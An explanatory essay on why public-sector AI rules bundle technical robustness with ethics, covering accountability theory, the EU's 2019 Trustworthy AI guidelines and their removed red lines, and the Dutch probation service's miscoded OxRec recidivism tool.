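# Why public-sector AI rules put technical robustness and ethics in one package

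## What the rules join together, and what accountability requires

Public authorities use automated systems to choose which benefit claims to check, to estimate whether an offender will reoffend, and for many smaller administrative decisions. Some systems apply rules that officials wrote, while others use machine learning, the main technique in present-day artificial intelligence (AI), to derive rules from past cases. Since the late 2010s, governments have issued guidelines, directives and laws for these systems. Most require the systems both to work reliably and to respect values such as fairness, privacy and human control.

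A benefits agency's system can fail on technical robustness or on ethics. It may misread a family's income and stop their payment, or it may compute correctly and stop a payment that the agency had no legal right to stop. The family loses the money either way, but an engineer can fix the first failure, while only someone with authority over policy can fix the second. Rules that combine both demands may help the public hold somebody to account, or they may make it harder to see who failed at what.

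Accountability matters more in government than in business. Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people can choose which technology companies to deal with, but not whether to deal with the state, which can fine them, seize their assets or imprison them. In return, public bodies answer to parliament, to auditors-general and to the courts under administrative law. Those checks depend on records, and Andrews complains that many government systems produce decisions without storing the legal rule and the data behind them, so an official has to reconstruct the reasoning by hand when someone appeals.

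### One benefits system, four things to get right

A hypothetical agency pays a housing allowance to 200,000 households. Every month, its software scores each household from 0 to 100 on its risk of being overpaid, and the agency suspends payments to the 500 highest-scoring households until an investigator has visited. A contractor built the score from ten years of investigation records.

A technically robust system does what its designers specified, accurately and consistently, despite errors, changed conditions or attacks. The housing system is not robust if it reads a missing income record as zero, or if claimants learn which answer on the form lowers their score. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that robustness bears on accountability more than engineers tend to notice, because nobody can test a system for deviations without first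 writing down what they expected of it.

Validity means that what the system computes is a sound measure of the thing the decision is about. The contractor's records show which households investigators caught, not which households received too much. If investigators spent the decade visiting two districts, the score will send them back there. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, give the standard example from criminal justice. Developers want to predict who will reoffend, but the data record only who was re-arrested, and police arrest some racial groups more often even for crimes that all groups commit at similar rates. A model can therefore predict re-arrest well but crime badly. It can also make the same error every time, so consistency does not establish validity. A workable rule is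 that robustness is about whether the output meets the specification, while validity is about whether the specification fits the world. The border is blurred in practice, since Coston and colleagues count accuracy in real use as part of validity.

Value requirements govern what a system may do to people. For the housing system, they might require the agency to give reasons for a suspension and let the household contest it. They might also forbid scoring by ethnic background, including through a proxy variable. A proxy variable is an input that stands in for another characteristic, as a neighbourhood code can for ethnicity.

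Finally, purpose is the policy goal the system serves. If the housing statute permits suspension only after an investigator has established an overpayment, suspending 500 households a month on suspicion is unlawful, even if the score is good.

Fairness depends on validity, even though validity looks like a technical matter. Coston and colleagues call validity a prerequisite for fairness and cite a finding by Kallus and Zhou on New York City's stop-and-frisk records. A model's error rates could be equal across groups among the people police had stopped, but differ significantly across groups among all the city's residents. The housing agency could make the same mistake. Its auditors might compare error rates among investigated households, find no difference between ethnic groups, and approve a score that treats those groups differently among the other households. A team that checks fairness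 while taking the score as given will miss this. This is a substantial argument for examining technical and ethical requirements together. Coston and colleagues add that attempts to align a model with values can backfire when nobody has dealt with earlier problems.

### Who would normally answer for each failure

Crossing the state of the software with the soundness of the purpose gives four combinations.

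| | Sound purpose | Unlawful or wrong purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **System works as specified** | No failure on these two counts; the agency still answers for validity and value requirements | The minister who set the policy, or the legislature if a statute authorises it |
| **System fails** | The developer for the defect; the agency for accepting and running it | Developer and agency for the defect, minister or legislature for the policy |

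Technical checking cannot detect the problem in the top right-hand cell. The contractor delivered what the contract specified and the agency ran it properly, so a search for software faults finds none. The best-known real case is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against benefit recipients.

The bottom right-hand cell is odder. Suppose a defect in the housing software drops half the names from each month's list, which halves the number of unlawful suspensions. An auditor who looks only at robustness will recommend fixing the defect, and the number of unlawful suspensions will then double.

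Validity and value requirements do not fit the grid neatly, because both can fail in the top-left cell, where everything appears to be in order. The agency is the natural party to answer for them, since it accepted past investigations as a stand-in for overpayment and decides how households may appeal. However, a contractor who knew the limits of the records and did not disclose them shares the blame.

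These assignments are harder to make in real organisations. Cooper and colleagues describe the problem of "many hands": one group formulates the task, another selects the data, a third trains the model, often using another company's components, and a fourth monitors it in use. They also describe how "bug" can serve as an excuse. If a developer promises 94 per cent accuracy, each wrong result falls within the promised 6 per cent. If accuracy later drops well below the promise, the developer can blame a bug when the cause was negligence or poor testing. Ministers can use the same excuse by calling an unlawful suspension a software error, which moves both the suspension and the blame for it from the right-hand column of the table to the left.

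### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, deliberately defines accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. Research on algorithms has since adopted this definition. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose mismanagement that it has no power to stop, and leave parliament to press the minister.

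This definition excludes some things that AI rules often count as accountability. Publishing the housing formula is transparency, which helps a forum but does not oblige anyone to answer to one. An impact assessment does not qualify by itself either. It is a written examination, usually done before deployment, of whom a system may affect and how the agency will limit the harm. Bovens treats accountability as mainly retrospective, so the assessment counts only once someone outside the agency can question the agency about it and hold the agency to what it wrote.

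Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, found this confusion in the rules themselves. They analysed 16 guidelines on public-sector AI from an inventory of 172 maintained by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Much of what appeared under the heading of accountability was ordinary safety and quality control, such as testing, monitoring and documentation. Loi and Spielkamp regard these as good practice, but not as accountability unless an outside party has a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, and some party, not necessarily the same one, can impose sanctions. They add that a right to question only the agency may be useless. If the contractor built its own priorities into the score, the official who answers the household's letter cannot explain them.

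A public body also answers to several forums, each with its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes". An administrative court would ask whether the housing statute allowed the suspension, an audit office would ask whether the system delivered what the agency paid for, and parliament would ask whether the policy was worth having.

Jonathan Koppell's *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005) argued that people who demand accountability often mean different things by it. He separated five meanings: transparency (whether a body disclosed what it did), liability (whether it faced consequences), controllability (whether it did what its superiors wanted), responsibility (whether it followed the rules) and responsiveness (whether it met the needs of the people it serves). He studied ICANN, the organisation that administers the internet's domain names, whose leaders faced these conflicting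 expectations through its first four years, and called the condition "multiple accountabilities disorder". The head of the housing agency could soon face the same problem. Publishing the formula would satisfy those who want transparency but would also help dishonest claimants get around it. The minister wants savings, households want the rent paid on time, and a director who compromises among all these demands may satisfy nobody.

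Bovens objects that Koppell's five meanings are too broad to establish whether a body is accountable at all, since they cannot be placed on one scale and some of them, such as responsiveness, are standards of good conduct and not mechanisms for enforcing it. The objection is fair as a matter of definition, but it does not refute Koppell's observation about conflicting expectations, which has since been tested empirically. *Conflictual Accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the chief executives of government agencies in seven countries, including Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Nearly all said that they answered to several important forums, but only about half thought that those forums wanted conflicting things. The paper also cites research in which competing demands led agencies to decide more carefully. The survey recorded what executives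 perceived, and a household waiting for its allowance might see more conflict than the director does. Still, the finding counts against assuming that two demands in one document must conflict. The danger arises when they do conflict and the rules do not say which demand prevails or who decides, for example when more personal data would make the housing score more accurate but less private.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that gaps in responsibility for AI result from design decisions about the technology and the institution. They reject the view that such gaps are unavoidable because nobody fully understands how the systems reach their results. They use the term "ethics sinks" for structures in which responsibility is lost, typically because people treat the machine as the responsible party. Accountability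 works on humans because humans care about losing rank, money or liberty. Punishing a digital system achieves nothing, because an operator can delete or rewrite it at will, so the responsibility has to rest with people. Those people do not need to understand the machinery in detail, just as a manager does not need to understand a subordinate's brain. They only need to be able to check whether the outputs are right. An agency that sets up a system without human lines of accountability, or without the means to check it, has therefore made a choice that Schmitz and Bryson want people to see as negligent.

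The argument is conceptual and uses no case studies. Its weakest step is the claim that officials can always check the outputs. Schmitz and Bryson's example is software that highlights disputed points in two documents, which a reader can check immediately. A risk score can't be checked this way, because the housing agency learns whether a household received too much only after visiting it, and it doesn't visit every household. Their main conclusion still holds, because the agency could visit a random sample of low-scoring households, and deciding not to is also a design decision. They also say that the person named as responsible must have real discretion. An official who signs off 500 suspensions in an afternoon, with no power to refuse any of them, has no such discretion and is there to take the blame.

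### One list, one assessment, one verdict

Rules can join robustness and value requirements in three separate steps, and can take the first without the others.

The first step is to put technical and ethical requirements in one list. Andrews describes high-integrity government systems as lawful, accurate and appealable, among other things, and the European Union's 2019 guidelines combine both kinds in seven requirements. In the housing case, the contractor is largely responsible for accuracy, the agency for appeals, and the minister partly for lawfulness. A combined list does little damage as long as each item keeps its own test and its own responsible party. Andrews worries that many lists have neither, and that without measurable minimum requirements, two systems can both pass as ethical yet have little in common.

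The second step is to examine everything in one assessment. The argument for this is that fairness depends on validity, so a joint team can trace an unfair result back to the investigation records. The argument against it is that the housing agency official who fills in the form can report that the software misreads incomes, but is badly placed to report that the minister's policy breaks the statute.

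The third step is to issue a single verdict, which discards information. Suppose an assessor gives the housing system 90 out of 100 for robustness and 30 for respecting claimants' rights, then averages the two to get 60. A second system that scores 60 on both gets the same result, though it needs different repairs by different people. If any score below 50 meant failure, the first system would fail, but if the agency published only "fail", the public still could not tell whether to write to the contractor or to the minister.

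Three tests determine whether an arrangement helps accountability or blurs it. The first is whether it finds failures, including failures of validity and purpose that leave the software running smoothly. The second is whether an outsider can tell from the published result what kind of failure occurred. The third is whether the result requires action from a named party that has the power to change what failed. A joint assessment of the housing system would pass only the first test if it discovered that the investigation records overrepresent two districts, but reported this only as a "medium risk" and required "the organisation" to take suitable measures.

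## The European Union's 2019 guidelines: why robustness joined an ethics list

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Its 52 members came from companies, universities, trade unions, and consumer and civil rights organisations. The Commission wanted them to write ethics guidelines for anyone who develops or uses AI, including public authorities, and policy recommendations for governments and EU institutions. The experts published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, recounts the history of the guidelines in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

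The guidelines are not binding, but their central phrase, "trustworthy AI", spread quickly. A month later the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used it in principles that 42 countries adopted. Several members of the EU group had also sat on the OECD's expert group.

### Three components and seven requirements

The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines set out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a result). The group derived seven requirements from these principles, then used the requirements to write a list of questions that organisations can ask about their own systems.

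The table gives the contents of each requirement as Smuha lists them. The right-hand column shows who could correct a failure at the hypothetical housing agency, and is not in the guidelines.

| Requirement | What the group put under it | Who could correct a failure at the housing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | The agency, which decides whether an official may overrule the score |
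| Technical robustness and safety | Security, fallback plan, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | Mostly the contractor |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, quality of data, access to data | The agency, which holds the records |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication | The contractor for traceability, the agency for its letters to households |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, stakeholder participation | Contractor and agency |
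| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, democracy | The minister, for the most part |
| Accountability | Auditability, reporting of negative impact, trade-offs, redress | The agency, or the legislature if the law provides no appeal |

The group did distinguish between developers, who should build the requirements into a system, and deployers, who should make sure that the systems they use meet them. But it addressed all seven requirements to both the contractor that develops a system and the agency that deploys it, and it gave the minister no separate role.

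Robustness appears twice in the guidelines. It is one of the three components, separate from ethics, and also one of the seven requirements, where it follows from an ethical principle, the prevention of harm. The text therefore supports two readings. An engineer could take it to require good software in addition to good ethics, and a philosopher could take it to treat good software as part of ethics.

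### The reasons for including it

AI HLEG's earlier *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had only two components. The first was "ethical purpose", which meant respect for fundamental rights, applicable regulation and core values. The second was technical robustness, which the group included because "a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm". In the final version the reason became that "even with good intentions, AI systems can cause unintentional harm". The point is the same, but the new wording no longer mentions the lack of human mastery and presents AI systems as the cause of the harm. The change is probably only editorial, but Schmitz and Bryson's warning about treating the machine as the responsible party applies to wording like this.

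The expert group tied technical robustness closely to the principle of preventing harm, and its reasoning is sound. Suppose that the minister, the agency and the contractor all mean well and the housing statute permits the suspensions, but the software reads a missing income record as zero. Families lose their rent money because of a programming error, a cause that an ethics list confined to intentions and values would have missed. In *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Ó Fathaigh (2019) writes that developers should take a preventative approach to risks.

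This is a good argument for putting robustness and ethics on one list, but not for having one team assess everything, and still less for publishing a single verdict. It establishes that good intentions need competent engineering, but leaves open whether such engineering does any good when the intentions are bad.

The draft also gives a reason that has more to do with markets. The group wrote that ethical purpose and robustness together would generate user trust and so help AI to spread, and it hoped to develop "a unique brand of AI" for Europe. This reason does support a single verdict, because customers choosing between products have little time to read seven separate findings, and a brand that certified robustness but did not cover privacy would not reassure many of them.

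The commercial reason is much weaker for government. As Andrews pointed out, people cannot choose whether to deal with the state, so a household cannot get its housing allowance from a more trustworthy agency. A general label of trustworthiness is of little use when a payment stops, because the household needs to know why and who can restart it.

### What "technical robustness and safety" covers

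The requirement has four headings in the guidelines, the last of which combines reliability with reproducibility.

"Resilience to attack and security" means protecting a system from people who might tamper with the data it learns from, extract the model, or break into the computers it runs on. A claimant who discovers which answer lowers the score poses a milder version of the same problem for the housing agency.

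A fallback plan sets out what a system does when something goes wrong. The group's examples are switching from statistical methods to fixed rules and asking for a human operator before continuing. If the income records failed to arrive one month, the housing software could stop producing its list of 500 names and alert an official. Systems that could do more damage need more protection.

Accuracy means making correct judgements, predictions or decisions. If a developer cannot eliminate errors, the group wants the system to indicate how likely they are. An investigator would treat a score of 90 differently after learning that four in ten households with that score had been paid correctly.

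Reliability means a system works properly across a range of inputs and situations. Reproducibility means it behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. This matters for accountability because if the housing agency reran last March's data and got a different 500 names, it could not explain to a court why it had suspended a particular family.

Most of this matches robustness in the narrow sense of doing what the designers specified. Accuracy goes further and involves validity, because a correct judgement has to be correct about something in the world. Under the guidelines, the housing agency's lopsided investigation records are partly a problem of accuracy, partly one of data quality (which the group placed under privacy and data governance) and partly one of unfair bias (under non-discrimination). Three people could each complete their part of the list without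 any of them asking whether the records are a sound proxy for overpayment. A joint assessment would help if the assessors compared their findings.

Vocabulary adds to the difficulty, and Smuha recalls that even "bias" meant different things to the computer scientists and the ethicists in the group. Statisticians call an estimate biased if it is systematically off target, whatever the social consequences, while ethicists usually use the word to mean that someone is treated unfairly. An engineer could truthfully tell the housing agency that the score is unbiased with respect to the investigation records, and the agency's ethics officer could take this as evidence that the score does not discriminate.

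The group also recognised that its requirements can conflict. In the draft, it warned that transparency may invite misuse, and that finding and correcting bias may require personal data that privacy rules protect. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, notes that explaining a decision can reduce accuracy. For conflicts between the three components, the final text advises only that "society should endeavour to align them", without specifying who in particular should do so. It gives better advice on trade-offs between principles, where whoever decides should give reasons, document the choice and answer for it. That at least creates a record that an auditor could use, although the guidelines do not specify who decides or who may ask to see the record.

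### Setting "lawful" aside

"Lawful" became a separate component because of the public consultation. Many commenters thought the draft conflated ethics with law. Some suspected "ethics washing", in which an organisation embraces voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text, then split the old "ethical purpose" component in two, so that a system would have to be lawful and ethical as well as robust.

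The guidelines include lawfulness as a component but give guidance only on the ethical and robust components, assuming that organisations already comply with the law. The group took this approach because the Commission had asked for ethics guidelines and an expert group has no power to make law. Smuha adds that many EU regulations already applied to AI, and that neither law nor ethics can replace the other.

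The assumption matters little for a company selling a music recommender, but it removes the most important question for a public authority, which may only do what the law empowers it to do. If the housing statute does not permit the suspensions, a team working through the assessment list would still start by assuming that it does. The team could spend months on fallback plans and accessible forms for a policy that a court would quickly strike down.

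The ethical component partly fills the gap by bringing fundamental rights back in. The group wanted organisations to assess, before development, whether a system might infringe rights such as freedom of expression. That assessment would catch a scheme that discriminated or intruded on private life, but it could easily miss one that infringed no well-known right and that the agency had no statutory power to run. Australia's Robodebt scheme had this kind of legal defect.

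### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the group's 52 experts, objected to the title. In a newspaper article published the week the guidelines appeared, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* excerpts the article.

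Many philosophers would agree, because they take trust to be reliance plus something more. In the standard illustration, from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Immanuel Kant took his walks so punctually that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because betrayal requires trust and they had only relied on his habits.

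Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. On affective accounts, it requires the trusted party's goodwill. On normative accounts, the trusted party must have an obligation and be responsible if they breach it. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020), whose targets include the EU guidelines, argues that AI satisfies neither account because it has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility. AI does satisfy a rational account, on which trust is just a well-founded expectation about performance, but Ryan argues that this describes reliance. He concludes that people can rely on AI but not trust it, and that calling it trustworthy diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it.

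Others have defended the term. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), argue that an artefact's function can give it obligations, much as a heart is supposed to pump blood, and that an AI system is trustworthy when it meets them. Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues, in *Keep Trusting!* (2023), accept that trust in AI differs from trust between people. They want to keep the word because reliability alone leaves out the values that designers build into a system, and those values matter to the people it affects.

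The expert group added its own reply after the consultation. In the revised text, it explains that "trustworthy AI" means the whole arrangement around a system, including the people who develop, deploy and use it. Smuha presents this as an answer to the objection about machines, and it is a fair answer philosophically, because the arrangement includes people who can keep or betray trust.

Much of the objection concerns the bundle's name rather than its contents. If the group had called its document "Guidelines for Acceptable AI", Baier's distinction would not have applied, but the housing software would still need accurate records, a fallback plan and an appeals procedure. Someone who thinks machines can only be reliable has no reason to drop fairness from the list, because they can address that requirement to the agency.

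Two parts of the objection would still apply under a different title. One is Ryan's worry about responsibility, which the group's reply may make worse. If "trustworthy" describes an arrangement that includes the contractor, the agency and the minister, a household that learns the arrangement is untrustworthy still doesn't know which of them let it down. The group answers the philosophers by counting people as part of the arrangement, but a forum that wants to question somebody must still identify them individually.

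The other is Metzinger's point that good, robust AI in the hands of an untrustworthy government "will enable more effective unethical behaviour". This point concerns engineering and power, so it applies whatever word the guidelines use in their title. Robustness has no fixed moral value of its own. In the earlier example, a defect halved the housing agency's unlawful suspensions. The function-based defence has trouble here too, at least if a system's function is whatever the agency designed it to do, because software that suspended payments unlawfully could be performing that function very well. The bundle can answer Metzinger's point only if it includes a test of purpose that a robust system can fail.

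A year later, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the group, wrote *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* for Tagesspiegel Background. They repeated his point that robust and reliable systems could serve bad ends, but called the Commission's sustained emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

### The removal of the red lines

The group had once considered such a test of purpose. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never permit. After several workshops, they drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

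According to Metzinger, the industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed from the document. In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) reported that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" and called the guidelines strongly industry-dominated. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, supported this account and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term was removed. Klöver and Fanta asked Bonefeld-Dahl about this, but she did not comment. They counted 23 company employees among the 52 experts, or 26 industry representatives including those from lobby associations, and four ethics specialists.

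Bonefeld-Dahl, by contrast, said that the group's work had been balanced and had not tilted towards industry, according to a magazine article republished as the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*. She said the aim was to avoid misuse without stopping European innovation. In *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement DIGITALEUROPE issued the day the guidelines were published, she called them a breakthrough by a very diverse group. Smuha stresses that the members adopted the text by consensus, so no stakeholder group could impose its views. Any member could have written a dissenting opinion, but none did. Metzinger also signed, and described the outcome as a compromise he was not proud of but "nevertheless the best in the world on the subject".

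Smuha also observes that divisions on the most controversial points, such as the risks of human-level AI and the principle of beneficence, often did not follow stakeholder groups. Independent reporting by Klöver and Fanta supports the first example. They say two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if a section on long-term risks stayed in. But Smuha does not list the red lines among the examples, so this observation does not show who removed them. A rule that requires general agreement also makes it hard for a bloc to insert something, but fairly easy for one to keep a prohibition out.

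The timing of the change in wording is clearer than the motives for it. The prohibited uses had already become "critical concerns" in the December 2018 draft, months before Metzinger went public, and a Microsoft executive praised that wording in the consultation. Some of the subjects survived in the final guidelines, which still discuss covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons. In DataEthics' *A human centric approach to AI*, another member of the group also says that it considered red lines or critical concerns from the outset, and that the guidelines describe them in very general terms.

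Calling a use a concern instead of a red line changes who decides. If citizen scoring were a red line, a court or a journalist would only have to establish that an agency was scoring citizens to show a breach, whereas a concern is left to the agency to weigh. The group did keep a firm rule that a system "should not proceed in that form" if nobody can find an ethically acceptable trade-off. It added that certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute. Metzinger's complaint that nothing is non-negotiable any more is therefore a little too strong. But the organisation that wants the system also judges whether an acceptable trade-off exists.

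The loss of the red lines matters more because the guidelines also leave out a chapter on lawfulness. Red lines would have let reviewers check a system's purpose against a published list, and a chapter on lawfulness would have let them check it against the statute. Without either, the guidelines give reviewers much more help with improving a system than with stopping one.

### From the list to self-assessment

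The assessment list was the least finished part of the guidelines. The group had planned to try it on a few real uses before publishing, but the Commission's nine-month deadline left no time for this. The members doubted the list was ready and proposed a trial period instead. From June to December 2019, the Commission invited public and private organisations to test the questions and report back through a survey, interviews and an online forum. The group published the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes it as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers.

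Floridi, who served on the expert group that wrote the guidelines, defended them in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* as a clear benchmark for responsible development. The list deserves some of that praise as preparation for an agency that wants to do well. A housing official who had never thought about a fallback plan would learn from it that the agency needs one. Klöver and Fanta, who criticized the politics harshly, found the text "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes that offered only buzzwords.

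The self-assessment offers much less for accountability. In Bovens's terms it has no forum, since no outsider has a right even to see the answers. The seventh requirement mentions audits and redress, but a voluntary text cannot give a household a right to either. Organisations could also answer only the questions they find easiest. A contractor can check reproducibility by running the software twice, but has no comparable test for how 500 suspensions a month affect society and democracy.

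Members and outside groups saw the problem at the time. Pachl asked who would be responsible when a system built by several companies went wrong. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, urged the Commission to clarify how trustworthy AI would be enforced and to set Europe's red lines after all. It also warned that civil society organisations would need more resources to participate meaningfully in the trial.

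Smuha replies that critics were wrong to blame the group for writing non-binding guidelines, since the Commission had ordered exactly that. The reply is fair to the experts, who went further in their second document, the policy recommendations of June 2019. There they asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Parts of the list later became binding through the EU's AI Act, which still refers to the seven requirements themselves as non-binding principles.

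## The Dutch probation algorithm whose formulas were swapped

In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate examined how the country's three probation organisations use algorithms. It looked at human control, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and governance. The first five correspond to requirements in the EU's 2019 guidelines, which gave organisations a checklist for assessing themselves. Here, outside inspectors did the assessment, and they read the source code.

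The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") in February 2026. The report's most serious findings concern OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, which estimates how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another offence. The probation service's software had calculated that likelihood incorrectly since the service introduced the tool in 2018.

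### Why probation officers used it

A Dutch probation officer advises prosecutors and judges on a suspect's or offender's personal circumstances and recommends conditions, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places, to make a new offence less likely. To prepare the advice, the officer gathers information on nine areas of life, including housing, money, addiction and attitude, then completes OxRec, which is compulsory. Immediately afterwards, the software prompts the officer to enter their own final judgement of the risk. In 2023 and 2024, officers completed OxRec about 43,500 times a year.

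The service adopted the tool to make its advice more objective. Officers may rely on gut feeling, and experience does little to correct it because they often don't find out whether someone they assessed reoffended. A calculation based on many similar people would give them something to compare their own view with. This is a sensible reason to use a statistical tool, but the same lack of feedback makes it hard for officers to notice when the tool is wrong.

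The Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* dates the tool's introduction to April 2018. The officer's report automatically includes the OxRec percentage and risk category, and according to the register, the report goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge. The inspectors found references to OxRec in 97 published court rulings, but Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings. The inspectors did not investigate how much the scores had influenced advice or sentences.

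### From thirteen characteristics to a percentage

Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, a statistical method, to relate people's characteristics to how soon they reoffended. The Dutch version uses 13 characteristics: sex, age, length of detention, current and past violent offences, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and psychiatric problems.

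Each answer raises or lowers the person's total by a number called a parameter. In the calculation for violent reoffending, being a woman lowers the total by 1.364 and misusing drugs raises it by 0.4117. The software then converts the total into a probability. In the standard form of a Cox model, the conversion is:

risk = 1 − S^exp(total)

Here S is the share of people with a total of zero who have not reoffended by the end of the period, and exp(total) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the total. A higher total always means a higher risk. Officers see percentages for one and two years, as well as a category. For any new offence, a risk below 30 per cent is low, 30 to 50 per cent is medium, and anything higher is high. For violent offences, the boundaries are 10 and 30 per cent.

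Two measures describe how good such estimates are. The area under the curve (AUC) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool gives 1. Calibration measures whether the percentages are right. If 100 people each have an estimated risk of 20 per cent, about 20 of them should reoffend, and if only 10 do, the tool overestimates the risk. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every estimate would ruin good calibration but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

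Before adopting OxRec, the probation service asked the developers to test it on data about 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The estimates were much too high, so the developers scaled them all down by the same factor. This corrected the average but could not improve the ranking, which was worse than in Sweden. The AUC had fallen from 0.75 to 0.68, or from "reasonable" to "limited" on the inspectorate's scale. Given 100 pairs of one person who reoffended and one who didn't, OxRec would rank the reoffender as the higher risk in 68 pairs instead of 75, while guessing would get 50 right.

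The lower AUC raises doubts about validity that would have existed even if the service's programmers had made no mistakes. The parameters came from data on Swedish prisoners, but the Dutch service also applied them to people who had never been detained and to suspects who had not been convicted. The definitions also differ for 11 of the 13 characteristics. For example, the Swedish researchers counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the Dutch service also counts volunteering and looking after one's children.

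Seena Fazel, the tool's developer, told NL Times (2026) that it was incorrect to say OxRec relied on older Swedish data, because the model had been "revised and adapted" for Dutch use. According to the inspectorate, however, the developers' revision only lowered everyone's result. The parameters that determine whether one person scores above another were still Swedish.

### Three defects in the code

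The inspectors compared the published formulas with the service's code, its version history and its design documents. They found three defects, all dating from 2018.

OxRec has one formula for people who have been detained and another for people who have not, and the software used each for the wrong group. As a result, it overestimated the risk for people who had not been detained and underestimated it for those who had.

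The software also counted anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, it applied the formula for detained people to everyone it counted as not detained. For a man detained for four months, the two errors therefore cancelled out, and he got the right formula. Fixing only the swap would have given him the wrong formula and an estimate that was too low.

The third defect was in the parameter for drug misuse. For general reoffending, meaning any new offence, the code contained 0.512 instead of 0.571. Suppose that this was the only defect, and that a man who misuses drugs received an estimated two-year risk of 49 per cent. Adding the missing 0.059 to his total multiplies the exponent in the formula by exp(0.059), or about 1.061. His chance of not reoffending then changes from 0.51 to 0.51^1.061, or about 0.49, so his risk should have been 51 per cent. The error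 is only two percentage points, but it puts him in the medium category instead of the high one. A man with an estimate of 40 per cent should have had 42 per cent, which is also in the medium category.

These are clear failures of technical robustness. The specification was public, and the software did not follow it. Someone could probably have found the swap in an afternoon by working out a few cases by hand and comparing them with the software's answers.

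The defects also mean that the AUC of 0.68 is for a version of OxRec that Dutch officers never used. AUC depends on how the estimates rank people, and that ranking changes when one group's estimates are raised and another's lowered, though not when every estimate is scaled by the same factor. Nobody has published an AUC for the version the officers used.

### What the simulation measured

To estimate the effect, the inspectors generated all possible combinations of OxRec's inputs, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk twice for each. One calculation used the developers' formulas and parameters, including the Dutch correction. The other reproduced the probation service's version.

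| Risk category in the service's version | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the service's version underestimated the risk in 75 per cent of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average. Where it overestimated, the average error was 6.2 points, and some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points. Most of these errors did not change the risk category. Estimates of 35 and 37 per cent, for example, are both medium. For violent reoffending, the errors averaged only about one point because the two swapped formulas differ less there.

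The percentages in the table are shares of possible input combinations, each counted once however common it is in real life. Half of the simulated offenders are women because sex has two values in the tool, and half have a severe mental illness such as psychosis for the same reason. No probation service has a caseload like that. The share of real clients that OxRec misclassified could therefore be above or below 21 per cent, depending on how common the combinations that lead to a wrong category are among them.

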